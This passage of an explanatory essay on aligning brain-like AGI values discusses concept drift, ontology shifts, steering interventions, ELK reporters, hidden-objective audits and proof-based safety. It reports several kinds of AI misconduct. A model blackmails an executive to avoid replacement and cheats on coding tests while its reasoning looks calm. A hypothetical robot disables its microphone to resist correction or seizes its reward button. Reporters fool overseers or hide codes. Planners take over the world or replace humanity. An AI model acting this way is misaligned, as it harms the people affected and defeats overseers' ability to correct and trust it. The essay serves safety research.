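Byrnes gives similar examples. A system might take over the world and stop human society from evolving, because change would make society a worse match for flourishing. Or it might wipe people out and run an endless modified version of The Sims, a video game about everyday life. He thinks the game might match flourishing better than anything the system could achieve with real people, though he doesn't think it would match well. He offers these as things that could go wrong, not as predictions.

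A weak planner would not reveal the problem. If it considered only the first two plans, it would start curing diseases, and its developers would be pleased. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that scores higher than every good plan. A planner that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a planner that considers ten million is almost certain to. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when someone optimises for it. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds that there is no principled difference between meeting a specification in a clever, unexpected way and exploiting a loophole in it, so developers who want the first will also get the second.

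The bad result in the table depends on several assumptions, and each suggests a way to block it.

*The concept lacks the right features.* Everyone in the videos was real and could make choices, so the system never had to learn that these things matter. If "the people are real" and "they choose how to live" each get a weight of 0.1 and the old features share the remaining 0.8, curing diseases scores 0.876, the frozen society 0.816 and the simulation 0.728. The new features fix this example, but a strong planner would keep searching for plans that satisfy all six features and violate a seventh. Byrnes thinks it is especially important for the system to regard the real world as real and videos as not real, and he suspects this may require training it in a robot body.

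If a located concept is the system's only goal, nothing else counts when it judges a plan. In Byrnes's longer discussion of such systems, several detectors judge each plan, including one for whether it resembles something an ethical person would plausibly do. Adding up their scores would be a mistake, because a very high score on one could make up for terrible scores on the rest. He would rather set a minimum for each, or let very high scores count for less and less. The simulation would presumably fail the ethical-person test however happy its inhabitants were, but he doubts that this test would be enough by itself.

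The system always chooses the plan that best matches the concept, even if the difference is slight. If it instead accepted any plan scoring above 0.8, it would have no reason to prefer the simulation to the cures, but no reason to avoid the simulation either, so something else would have to decide between them.

*Only the outcome counts.* Byrnes's account of the villain suggests that this assumption may be false for a brain-like system. The thought of replacing everyone with a simulation includes the disappearance of human flourishing, and the system should find that part awful, just as the moon-lover hates the thought of an explosion on the moon. This is probably the best reason to think the plan is safer than the table suggests. But the protection depends on how the system pictures the change. If it simulated each person after a natural death and discouraged people from having children,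 it might never picture a moment when human flourishing disappeared.

### Three ways a concept can stop working

A concept that works well on the day of the edit may not keep working. Three different changes could undermine it:

- *Drift*: the concept stays the same, but the pattern of activity that encodes it moves. The system understands flourishing as well as ever, but different units now represent it.
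- *Ontology shift*: the categories behind the concept break up. A medieval doctor might have believed that a person flourishes when the four humours are in balance. Once he learned modern physiology, he would have no humours left to balance, although nobody's body had changed.
- *New cases*: the world changes so that it no longer resembles the examples. Someone might make a thousand digital copies of a woman's mind, and the system would have to judge whether a thousand people were flourishing, or one, or none.

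They can occur together, and it may not be clear which of them caused a detector to fail. But a designer who mistakes one for another may apply a remedy that does nothing.

### Drift

Drift is the easiest to express in numbers. Suppose a detector's weights point in the same direction as the pattern for flourishing, and both have length 1. When the concept is active, the detector's signal is the cosine of the angle between them. If the weights stay fixed and the pattern turns, the signal falls:

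| Angle the pattern has turned | Signal from the fixed detector |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.00 |

With two units, the pattern for flourishing would turn from (1, 0) to (0.50, 0.87) at 60° and (0, 1) at 90°, while the detector kept reading only the first unit. If the detector first gave flourishing a valence of 10, it would give it 5 at 60°, and a habit with a valence of 6 would outrank it. At 90°, the system would still fully understand flourishing but not value it. If the pattern for applause had moved into the old direction, the system would value applause instead.

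How fast the signal fades depends on how the pattern moves. If the pattern turned by 1° a day, always in the same direction, the signal would halve in 60 days. If it turned by the same amount but in a new random direction each day, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the turns would mostly not add up, and the signal would take about 4,550 days, or twelve years, to halve.

Neuroscientists have observed something like this in animals. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) tracked neurons in mice that had learned to turn left or right in a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many neurons changed which part of the task they responded to, though the mice kept performing well.

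An experiment on smell resembles the fixed detector even more closely. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational Drift in Primary Olfactory Cortex*, recorded from neurons in mice as they smelled different odours. A linear classifier trained on the first day's recordings did little better than chance after 32 days, even though the activity recorded on any one day was still enough to tell the odours apart easily. Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise the pattern of activity it produced. Smelling the same odour every day slowed the drift, but only while the exposure continued. If value concepts behaved the same way, attaching a strong feeling to one would not stabilise its pattern.

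Other recordings are more reassuring. In *Long-Term Stability of Cortical Population Dynamics Underlying Consistent Behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) found that when monkeys made practised movements, the combined activity of many neurons followed much the same course for up to two years, once recordings from different days were mathematically aligned. Animals also keep their skills and many of their fears for a long time, so their brains must either adjust the connections that read a drifting pattern or read something more stable. None of these experiments involved an abstract value.

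Byrnes thinks drift may turn out not to be a problem, since brains are much better than artificial networks at learning new things without overwriting old ones. A design like Monty's might drift less than one large network. But a brain-like system would keep learning after its developers finished editing it, so they couldn't assume the pattern would stay where they found it.

### When the categories break up

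*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) analyses ontology shift in an agent whose goal refers to the states of its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, its goal may become undefined, and the agent can't plan towards it until someone or something translates it into the terms of the new model.

De Blanc's approach was to look for a correspondence between the states of the two models that preserves how they behave, meaning what the agent observes in each state and where its actions lead. The correspondence can be a matter of probability. A new state then inherits an average of the old values:

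*U*(new state *s*) = Σ P(*t* | *s*) *U*(old state *t*)

where P(*t* | *s*) is the degree to which the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*.

Suppose the old model has only two states for a person, flourishing (worth 10) and not flourishing (worth 0). The new model also contains digital copies of people. A running copy talks and jokes like a flourishing person, so it might correspond to the first state with probability 0.9 and be worth 9. A paused copy does nothing, so it might correspond to that state with probability 0.1 and be worth 1. The agent can plan again, but the translation makes a copy's value depend on its behavior. Many people would say the value depends on whether the copy feels anything, and two states can produce identical behavior even if only one involves feeling.

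The method also assumes that the agent's two models are explicit lists of states. In a brain-like system, the concept of flourishing would probably be a loose bundle of associations. It would change gradually, rather than being replaced all at once, as learning strengthened some associations and weakened others. Under Byrnes's plan, the developers have no control over what the concept eventually becomes.

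### Proposed remedies

**Retraining the detector.** Developers could periodically show the system the same labelled videos and refit the detector. This should work well against drift, because the labels would still be correct and only the pattern's direction would have changed. If the pattern turned by 5° between sessions, the signal would never fall below 0.996. The videos would be less useful after an ontology shift, because two new concepts might fit all the old labels equally well, and the refitted detector could track either one. The developers would also have no labels for new cases until they decided what the right answers were.

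The system could also label its own experience. Byrnes considers a goose's "mother" detector that treats anything it identifies with 95% confidence as certain, and learns from that label. The detector might keep up with a pattern that drifts over time. It might also reinforce its own mistakes until it responded to noise, because nothing independent would correct it.

One reader suggested fixing the system's categories in advance, such as objects in three-dimensional space, so that programmers could refer to them directly. This would prevent some shifts and make it easier to distinguish happy people from pictures of them. But the reader conceded that the system would probably not count digital minds as people unless someone programmed it to.

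Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect edge cases, where a system's concepts break down. Detectors that usually agree might start to give conflicting scores, or the system might find a plan appealing and then unappealing as it attended to different aspects. The program wouldn't need to understand the plan. In the earlier example, a high score for flourishing and a very low one for ethical conduct should set off an alarm. If flourishing were the only detector, though, the simulation's 0.910 would look like an ordinary success. An alarm based on disagreement works only if the detectors make different mistakes.

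**Doing nothing when in doubt.** The alarm could give the current plan negative valence, so that the system dropped it. A system that did this too often would be paralysed, which Byrnes considers harmless unless inaction is itself dangerous, as it would be if the system were controlling a falling aeroplane. The danger is that if a system is too cautious to be useful, developers will probably make it less cautious until it gets things done, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution will be enough.

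**Asking people.** The alarm could instead stop the system and send its current activity to a person, who would decide whether the plan was good. This works for an image classifier because the person can look at the puzzling image. But a person may not be able to read a puzzling thought, and Byrnes expects the alarm to go off far more often than people could handle.

Byrnes thinks communication would work better if the system wanted to ask questions. It could then choose them carefully and learn when its supervisors wished to be consulted. But "wanting to ask" is also a learned concept that could fail in a new case. The supervisor might be drunk, or the system might ask a leading question without recognising that as a problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a helpful enough system will correct such faults in itself, because it will want to become what people would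 like it to be. Byrnes doesn't find this convincing, because a safeguard that depends on the system's motives can't be relied on to catch a mistake in those motives.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term **concept extrapolation** for safely extending a concept from the cases in which a system learned it to new cases. In one test he helped develop, every smiling face in a set of labelled photographs has the word "HAPPY" printed on it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or the word. A second, unlabelled set combines expressions and words freely. The system should detect the ambiguity, form both versions of the concept, and let a person choose between them.

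This is better than waiting for an alarm, because the system identifies the ambiguity before it has to act. It could also give people much easier questions to answer. One version of flourishing might count only biological people, for example, and another might include digital copies. But someone still has to choose, and Byrnes points out that no obvious fact settles what flourishing "really" means for people who have merged with computers. The system can also offer only the versions it has generated. If neither includes freedom of choice, a person who picks the better one may still end up in the frozen society.

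### Hawkins's case for a system without drives

This work is necessary only if a cortex-like system needs values. Hawkins, who compares the cortex to a map, thinks it doesn't. In the chapter of *A Thousand Brains* (2021) on the existential risks of machine intelligence, he argues that the classic story of a machine relentlessly pursuing its first instruction requires two unlikely things. The machine must accept one request and then ignore all later ones, and it must be able to seize enough resources to prevent people from stopping it. He also expects engineers to build in safeguards, just as they build cars that brake for obstacles whatever the driver is doing.

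His colleagues on the Thousand Brains Project take a similar position. In a thread on the project's forum, *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, markellingsen asked whether its approach was amoral, and Viviane Clay compared this to asking whether a map has ethics. She expects that Monty will be able to learn models of ethics and religion too once it can learn abstract concepts, and says the user will decide what to do with them.

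This is a good answer for a system that people only consult. But the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* says the finished system will be able to output motor commands, and names robotics as its most natural application. Hawkins agrees that a robot doing construction on Mars would need motivation to work rather than lie in the sun all day. In his description of a person looking for food, an older part of the brain reacts with alarm to information about tigers from the cortex.

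Byrnes's reply focuses on that older part, which he calls the "Judge". If the Judge understood the world, it would need motives of its own, and the same problem would arise again. If it is a simple program, it can't understand what a Mars colony is. It would have to learn which patterns in the cortex to favour, starting with the colony, then the oxygen machine the colony needs, then the machine's gear and the gear's lubricant. Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. The program may reward something other than what its designers want, such as a high share price instead of a well-run company. Or the learned scores may not match what the program rewards. Hawkins's book illustrates the second possibility, since it encourages people to use their cortex to thwart their older drives.

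One reader suggested that the Judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good plans, with no motives of its own. Byrnes agreed this was possible but asked what examples the developers would train it on. Choosing those examples raises the same problems as using labelled clips.

He also thinks that Hawkins misdescribes the disobedient machine. A robot can disobey even if no one builds it to ignore later requests. Suppose a robot wants only to fetch coffee and sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that if it hears the request, it will obey and the coffee will never arrive. It still judges plans by whether they get coffee, so it prefers to switch off its microphone. Likewise, a safeguard such as a simple program that blocks the robot from copying itself may work for a while, but a clever robot that wants copies will look for a way around it.

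Participants on the forum of Numenta, Hawkins's company, debated this in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. One objected that a sensible robot would want to please its owner, not to get coffee, so its goal would not be threatened if the owner changed the order. Byrnes agreed that this would be a much better goal and asked how anyone would install it. If the owner rewards the robot by pressing a button, the robot might come to like the owner's approval, the owner pressing the button, or simply the button going down. In the last case, it would do best to take the button and press it itself.

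Another participant defended a version of Hawkins's view that avoids robots. People could use an artificial cortex only for prediction, asking it whether it will rain next month, for example, without giving it drives or rewarding it for the answer. A third participant replied that even answering is an action, so something must still select it. That doesn't seem to follow, because a person could read a forecast from the system's activity without the system choosing to say anything.

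Byrnes was once attracted to this idea. He now doubts that such a system would be very capable, because he thinks rewards teach a mind how to think as well as what to do. Without them, it might never learn to break a hard problem into parts or abandon an approach that isn't working. Language models are some evidence against his view, since they learn a great deal just by predicting text. If a purely predictive cortex turned out to be useful enough, its owners would have no need to give it human flourishing or anything else as a goal. They would still have to avoid connecting it to a robot, which the project's plans suggest they won't want to do.

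## Checking that the right concept was found and that it guides behaviour

If developers give a high valence to a pattern that only resembles honesty, the system will pursue whatever the pattern actually represents. They therefore have to check the pattern before making this edit and continue checking it as long as the system keeps learning. The statement "this is the system's honesty concept" can contain four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

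| Claim about the pattern | Test that supports it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| *Association*: it goes with honesty | It predicts the correct labels on new examples | It does no better than chance on new examples |
| *Meaning*: it stands for honesty itself | It follows honesty in cases that separate honesty from its usual companions | In those cases it follows a companion, such as a satisfied listener |
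| *Influence*: it affects decisions | Changing the pattern changes how honestly the system acts, and little else | The system acts the same however much the pattern changes |
| *Persistence*: all this will continue in new situations | The results hold in unfamiliar situations and after further learning | They fail in one of those situations |

The detector that responds only to exposed deception would pass the test of association with a score of 99%, but it would fail the test of meaning because it would miss successful lies.

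A concept can influence a system's behaviour without the system valuing what the concept represents. The landlord who uses his concept of fairness to set rents would ask for different rents without it, but he doesn't value fairness. To find out whether a system values honesty, developers also have to check that the concept's effect is in the right direction, so that honest plans have higher valence than dishonest ones even when dishonesty would have no bad consequences for the system.

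### Strengthening and removing a pattern

Researchers test influence by changing a pattern while the system runs and watching what it does. Let *h* be the activity of one layer and *v* the pattern, scaled to length 1. The two basic interventions are

strengthening: *h*(new) = *h* + *sLv*

removal: *h*(new) = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

where *L* is the average length of *h* in that layer and *s* is the strength of the push. A strength of 0.05 adds a push 5% as long as typical activity, and a negative strength pushes the other way. Removal deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest. With two units, *h* = (3, 4), *v* = (1, 0) and *L* = 5, strengthening at 0.05 gives (3.25, 4) and removal gives (0, 4).

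Researchers can strengthen a pattern (*steering*) to see how it can affect behaviour, or remove it to see whether the system needs it. If removal changes nothing, the system may still be using another copy of the concept, and a system built from cortical columns might have hundreds. A large change to the system's activity can disrupt behaviour whatever its direction, so researchers need to compare steering with a random change of the same size and check that unrelated skills remain intact.

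### What emotion patterns do in a language model

One of the most detailed intervention studies looked at emotions in a conventional network rather than values in a brain-like one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word or its direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activity varied during neutral conversations, and took what remained as the pattern for that emotion.

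The patterns passed some tests of meaning as well as tests of association. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became dangerous, though only the number in the message changed. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a similar precaution, using input texts without emotion words so that such words can't cause the differences in activity.

The researchers then tested whether the concepts influenced the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, and rated the activities the way chess players are rated. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the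 time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile" strengthened. This resembles a change in valence, though the model was only stating preferences.

Two more experiments measured misconduct. In one, the model acted as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and learned that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. In the other, it had to complete seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass.

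| Intervention | Blackmail (strength 0.05) | Cheating on code (strength 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | about 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | about 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | about 65% |

Anthropic's study summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports a blackmail rate of 22% for an early, unreleased version of the model without any intervention. The released version rarely blackmails anyone, so further training can change what a model does in the same situation. This is a reason to repeat the tests on each new version.

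Pushing the model towards calm reduced blackmail and cheating, but the side effects were substantial. Pushes towards calm, happiness or love all made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. For example, when a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the model normally suggested testing this with a dated painting and a witness, but after a push towards "loving" it praised the user's gift. Pushing the model away from these emotions made it harsh.

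Strengthening an emotion didn't always strengthen its effect. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong push made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

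Steering the model towards desperation sometimes made it cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An overseer reading only the transcript would have seen no sign of the cause. Measuring the desperation pattern might have helped, but it wouldn't have shown whose desperation the pattern represented. The pattern was active both when the model read the executive's pleas to keep his affair quiet and when it planned its blackmail. The first-person problem therefore arises here too, in a system that spends much of its training predicting other people's words.

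Other studies suggest that such patterns are common, though the sizes of their effects are hard to compare. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports consistent emotion patterns across languages. Its interventions worked worst in Hindi, where their average effect was still roughly 50%. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports successful steering in all nine models it tested. At similar steering strengths, the measured change in activity ranged from less than 20 in one model to more than 7,500 in another. Much of this difference came from how strongly each model's activity tends to point in the same few directions, not from how strongly the model represents emotions.

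The closest parallel for values themselves comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who removed honesty-related patterns and found an effect only in the model with extra training in ethical reflection. The same patterns may therefore affect one system but not another.

The intervention method should carry over to a brain-like system better than these percentages will. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's mood lasts. The Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach researchers about those in brains. A brain-like system might have lasting states driven by its Steering Subsystem, and a brief intervention might not imitate them well.

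### Why an effect does not prove meaning

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a pattern can change a model's output simply because the model uses it to predict text. A model trained on many stories about desperate people can produce desperate behaviour without having anything like an emotion of its own.

It is also uncertain which concept the researchers changed. The words that the "desperate" pattern promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt". If the pattern partly represents a lack of time, steering the model towards urgency alone might also have increased blackmail.

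The same doubt would arise with honesty. Suppose a system has 20 faulty cars to sell, and buyers will ever discover the faults in only ten of them. Researchers find a pattern that makes the system admit faults, and they have two theories about what the pattern means.

| Test | If it means "hiding this would be dishonest" | If it means "the buyer would find out" |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it in every sale | 20 faults admitted | 20 faults admitted |
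| Remove it in every sale | 0 faults admitted | 0 faults admitted |
| Leave it alone | 20 faults admitted | 10 faults admitted |

Both interventions give the same results under either theory, because a strong enough push makes the system act as if every buyer would find out. Researchers can distinguish the theories only by observing the system's ordinary behaviour, and only if they know about the ten faults that buyers never discover. They could make sure they know by planting the faults themselves.

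### A reporter that learns what people would believe

Planting faults works as long as people understand the faults they plant. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system whose plans are too complicated for people to understand. The system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People score some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the system carries out the sequence with the highest predicted score.

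One of those sequences might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would still show a diamond. But the predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't have predicted that video. The developers want to extract this hidden, or "latent", knowledge. Adding more cameras would help for a while, but the system might then find plans that fooled all of them.

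Christiano and colleagues' first suggestion is a *reporter*, an extra network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on simple cases in which people are confident of the answer. Byrnes's thought assessors are reporters in this sense, since they too learn from human labels to read a world-model. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

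- A *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give different answers only when the video would mislead people, and people can't label those cases reliably. If some training videos fool the labellers, training favours the simulator, just as mislabelled clips favoured the detector of exposed deception. Even if the labellers make no mistakes, their labels don't favour the translator.

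Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an everyday example. A simple language model was asked what happens when someone breaks a mirror, and it answered that the mirror is broken. A more advanced model answered that the person gets seven years of bad luck, because it had learned what people say about mirrors.

The three wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC's first technical report* describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which makes it closely related to the pointers problem. ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals and gives counterexamples to the main types.

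One proposal is to penalise a reporter for sudden changes of answer. Suppose a thief hides each theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. He takes one second to raise it the first time and half that time on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, so a direct translator answers "no diamond" both times, while a human simulator switches to "yes". But the predictor might store facts in something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the activity but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then also change suddenly, and it would be penalised too.

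Another proposal rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful. But the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing that helps the second system while the answers mislead people. A third proposal limits how much of the predictor's activity the reporter may read. But working out what people will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true.

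The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that survived the simpler counterexamples, but it had a harder counterexample for each of these families. The counterexamples are hypothetical, since the Center wants a method that works even in the worst case. They show that good answers in training don't guarantee that a reporter won't turn into a human simulator, but they don't show that an ordinary reporter usually would.

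Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally, a real diamond explains why millions of pixels form its image, why different cameras agree, and why it looks the same from one moment to the next. If a picture in front of the lens explains these patterns instead, the system should raise an alarm. Developers wouldn't have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, but they would need a precise account of what counts as "the reason" for a prediction. Harmless new reasons could also set off the alarm.

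Even a direct translator might not be enough, because its answers can only be as good as the model it translates. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans in which the diamond has a definite location, but with some reasonable predictor designs the answer would be "yes" wherever the diamond was.

### Blind audits

Anthropic researchers have tested whether people can discover an unknown goal when, unlike the diamond's owners, they don't know what to ask about.

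In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are separate programs that developers often use to score a model's answers during training, and they make mistakes. The trained model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, for example. Its training data included invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, and it exploited even some that its training had never rewarded.

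Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to automated auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

| Auditor | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | The model's internals and its training data | All three found the goal |
| One human team | Conversations with the model | Did not find it |
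| A single automated auditor | Conversations and tools for reading internals | 13% of attempts |
| Many automated auditors pooling their findings | The same | 42% of attempts |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour. Access seems to have mattered a great deal, though the comparison is weak because the restricted group had only one team. The task may also have been easier than it would be with a brain-like system, because the training data included documents that described the mistakes outright. Those documents are a strong clue, and a system that learned by watching and acting might leave nothing comparable. The game did not measure false alarms, because every team examined a model that had a hidden goal.

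### A thousand false alarms

False alarms would be a serious problem in a large world-model. Suppose a system has a million concepts, and a detector for dangerous ones wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each pass then flags about 1,000 harmless concepts. If five concepts are truly dangerous and the detector finds all five, the chance that a given flag is right is

5 / (5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.5%

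At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to check them all, and the system would keep learning during that time. The ten million entries that Byrnes imagines would produce 10,000 false alarms.

A second detector would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one if it had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent. But two detectors trained on the same clips will probably share many mistakes. Testing which concepts influence the system's plans may help more. If only 10,000 of the million concepts noticeably change the valence of any plan, the first detector would raise about ten false alarms among them. Still, a concept with no influence in the tests might gain some later, for instance when the system first has a chance to copy itself.

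A designer who searches many patterns for a single concept may also find one that fits only by chance. Suppose the designer has 20 labelled examples, and each pattern is either active or inactive in each one. A pattern that switches on and off at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels, so among a million such patterns, about one will match by luck. With 40 labelled examples, a lucky match among the million patterns is extremely unlikely.

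### The hope of proof

Testing can never fully establish persistence. If a concept passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time in situations like those tested. At a failure rate of 1%, a system that made 10,000 decisions a day would get about 100 wrong. Some researchers therefore want a mathematical guarantee.

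In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues ask for three things: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. The proof need not promise perfect safety. It might establish that

P(the specification fails | the system's behaviour, the world model) ≤ ε

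where ε is a very small number that people have agreed to accept.

Byrnes would like to prove claims about a system's motives, for example that a system with a given world-model and given thought assessors definitely wants to be honest, but he thinks this is most likely impossible. A proof might show that activity in pattern 387294 always raises a plan's valence by at least 2, because that is a statement about numbers in the system. It would be a proof about honesty only if pattern 387294 means honesty, and Byrnes sees no way to prove this for a fuzzy concept in a model that keeps changing. Another difficulty is that the system may consider plans that would create a world unlike any it has encountered.

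Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal avoids part of this difficulty. The world model in their proof can be separate from whatever the AI system has learned, so people could write it in a form they understand, perhaps with help from AI, and criticise it before relying on it. The verifier could then check the system's proposed actions without interpreting its internal computations. The researchers point out that engineers already expect quantitative guarantees in other fields where failures kill people.

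This argument is strongest when the specification concerns something measurable, such as the concentration of a toxic gas. To guarantee honesty, the world model would have to represent what people believe, and the specification would have to define deception. If that definition were poor, a valid proof could still allow a misleading half-truth. Byrnes finds the paper's discussion of readable world models helpful, but he would instead use such a model as a reference to match against the system's own.

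Wentworth suggests that developers may not need a precise definition of every human concept. If corrigibility is a natural abstraction, defining it rigorously might be enough. Byrnes replied that the definition would have to identify corrigibility in any future world the system might bring about, and he doubts that anyone can find such a definition.

Apart from the problem of definitions, their exchange also raised the danger of overlooking an invention's harmful consequences. In Wentworth's example, someone wants a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether people could turn the design into a bomb. Byrnes thinks that training inventors to look for such consequences would help, but that no person or AI system will foresee all of them. The inventor's values may be good, so proving that a system shared them would not stop people from building the bomb.
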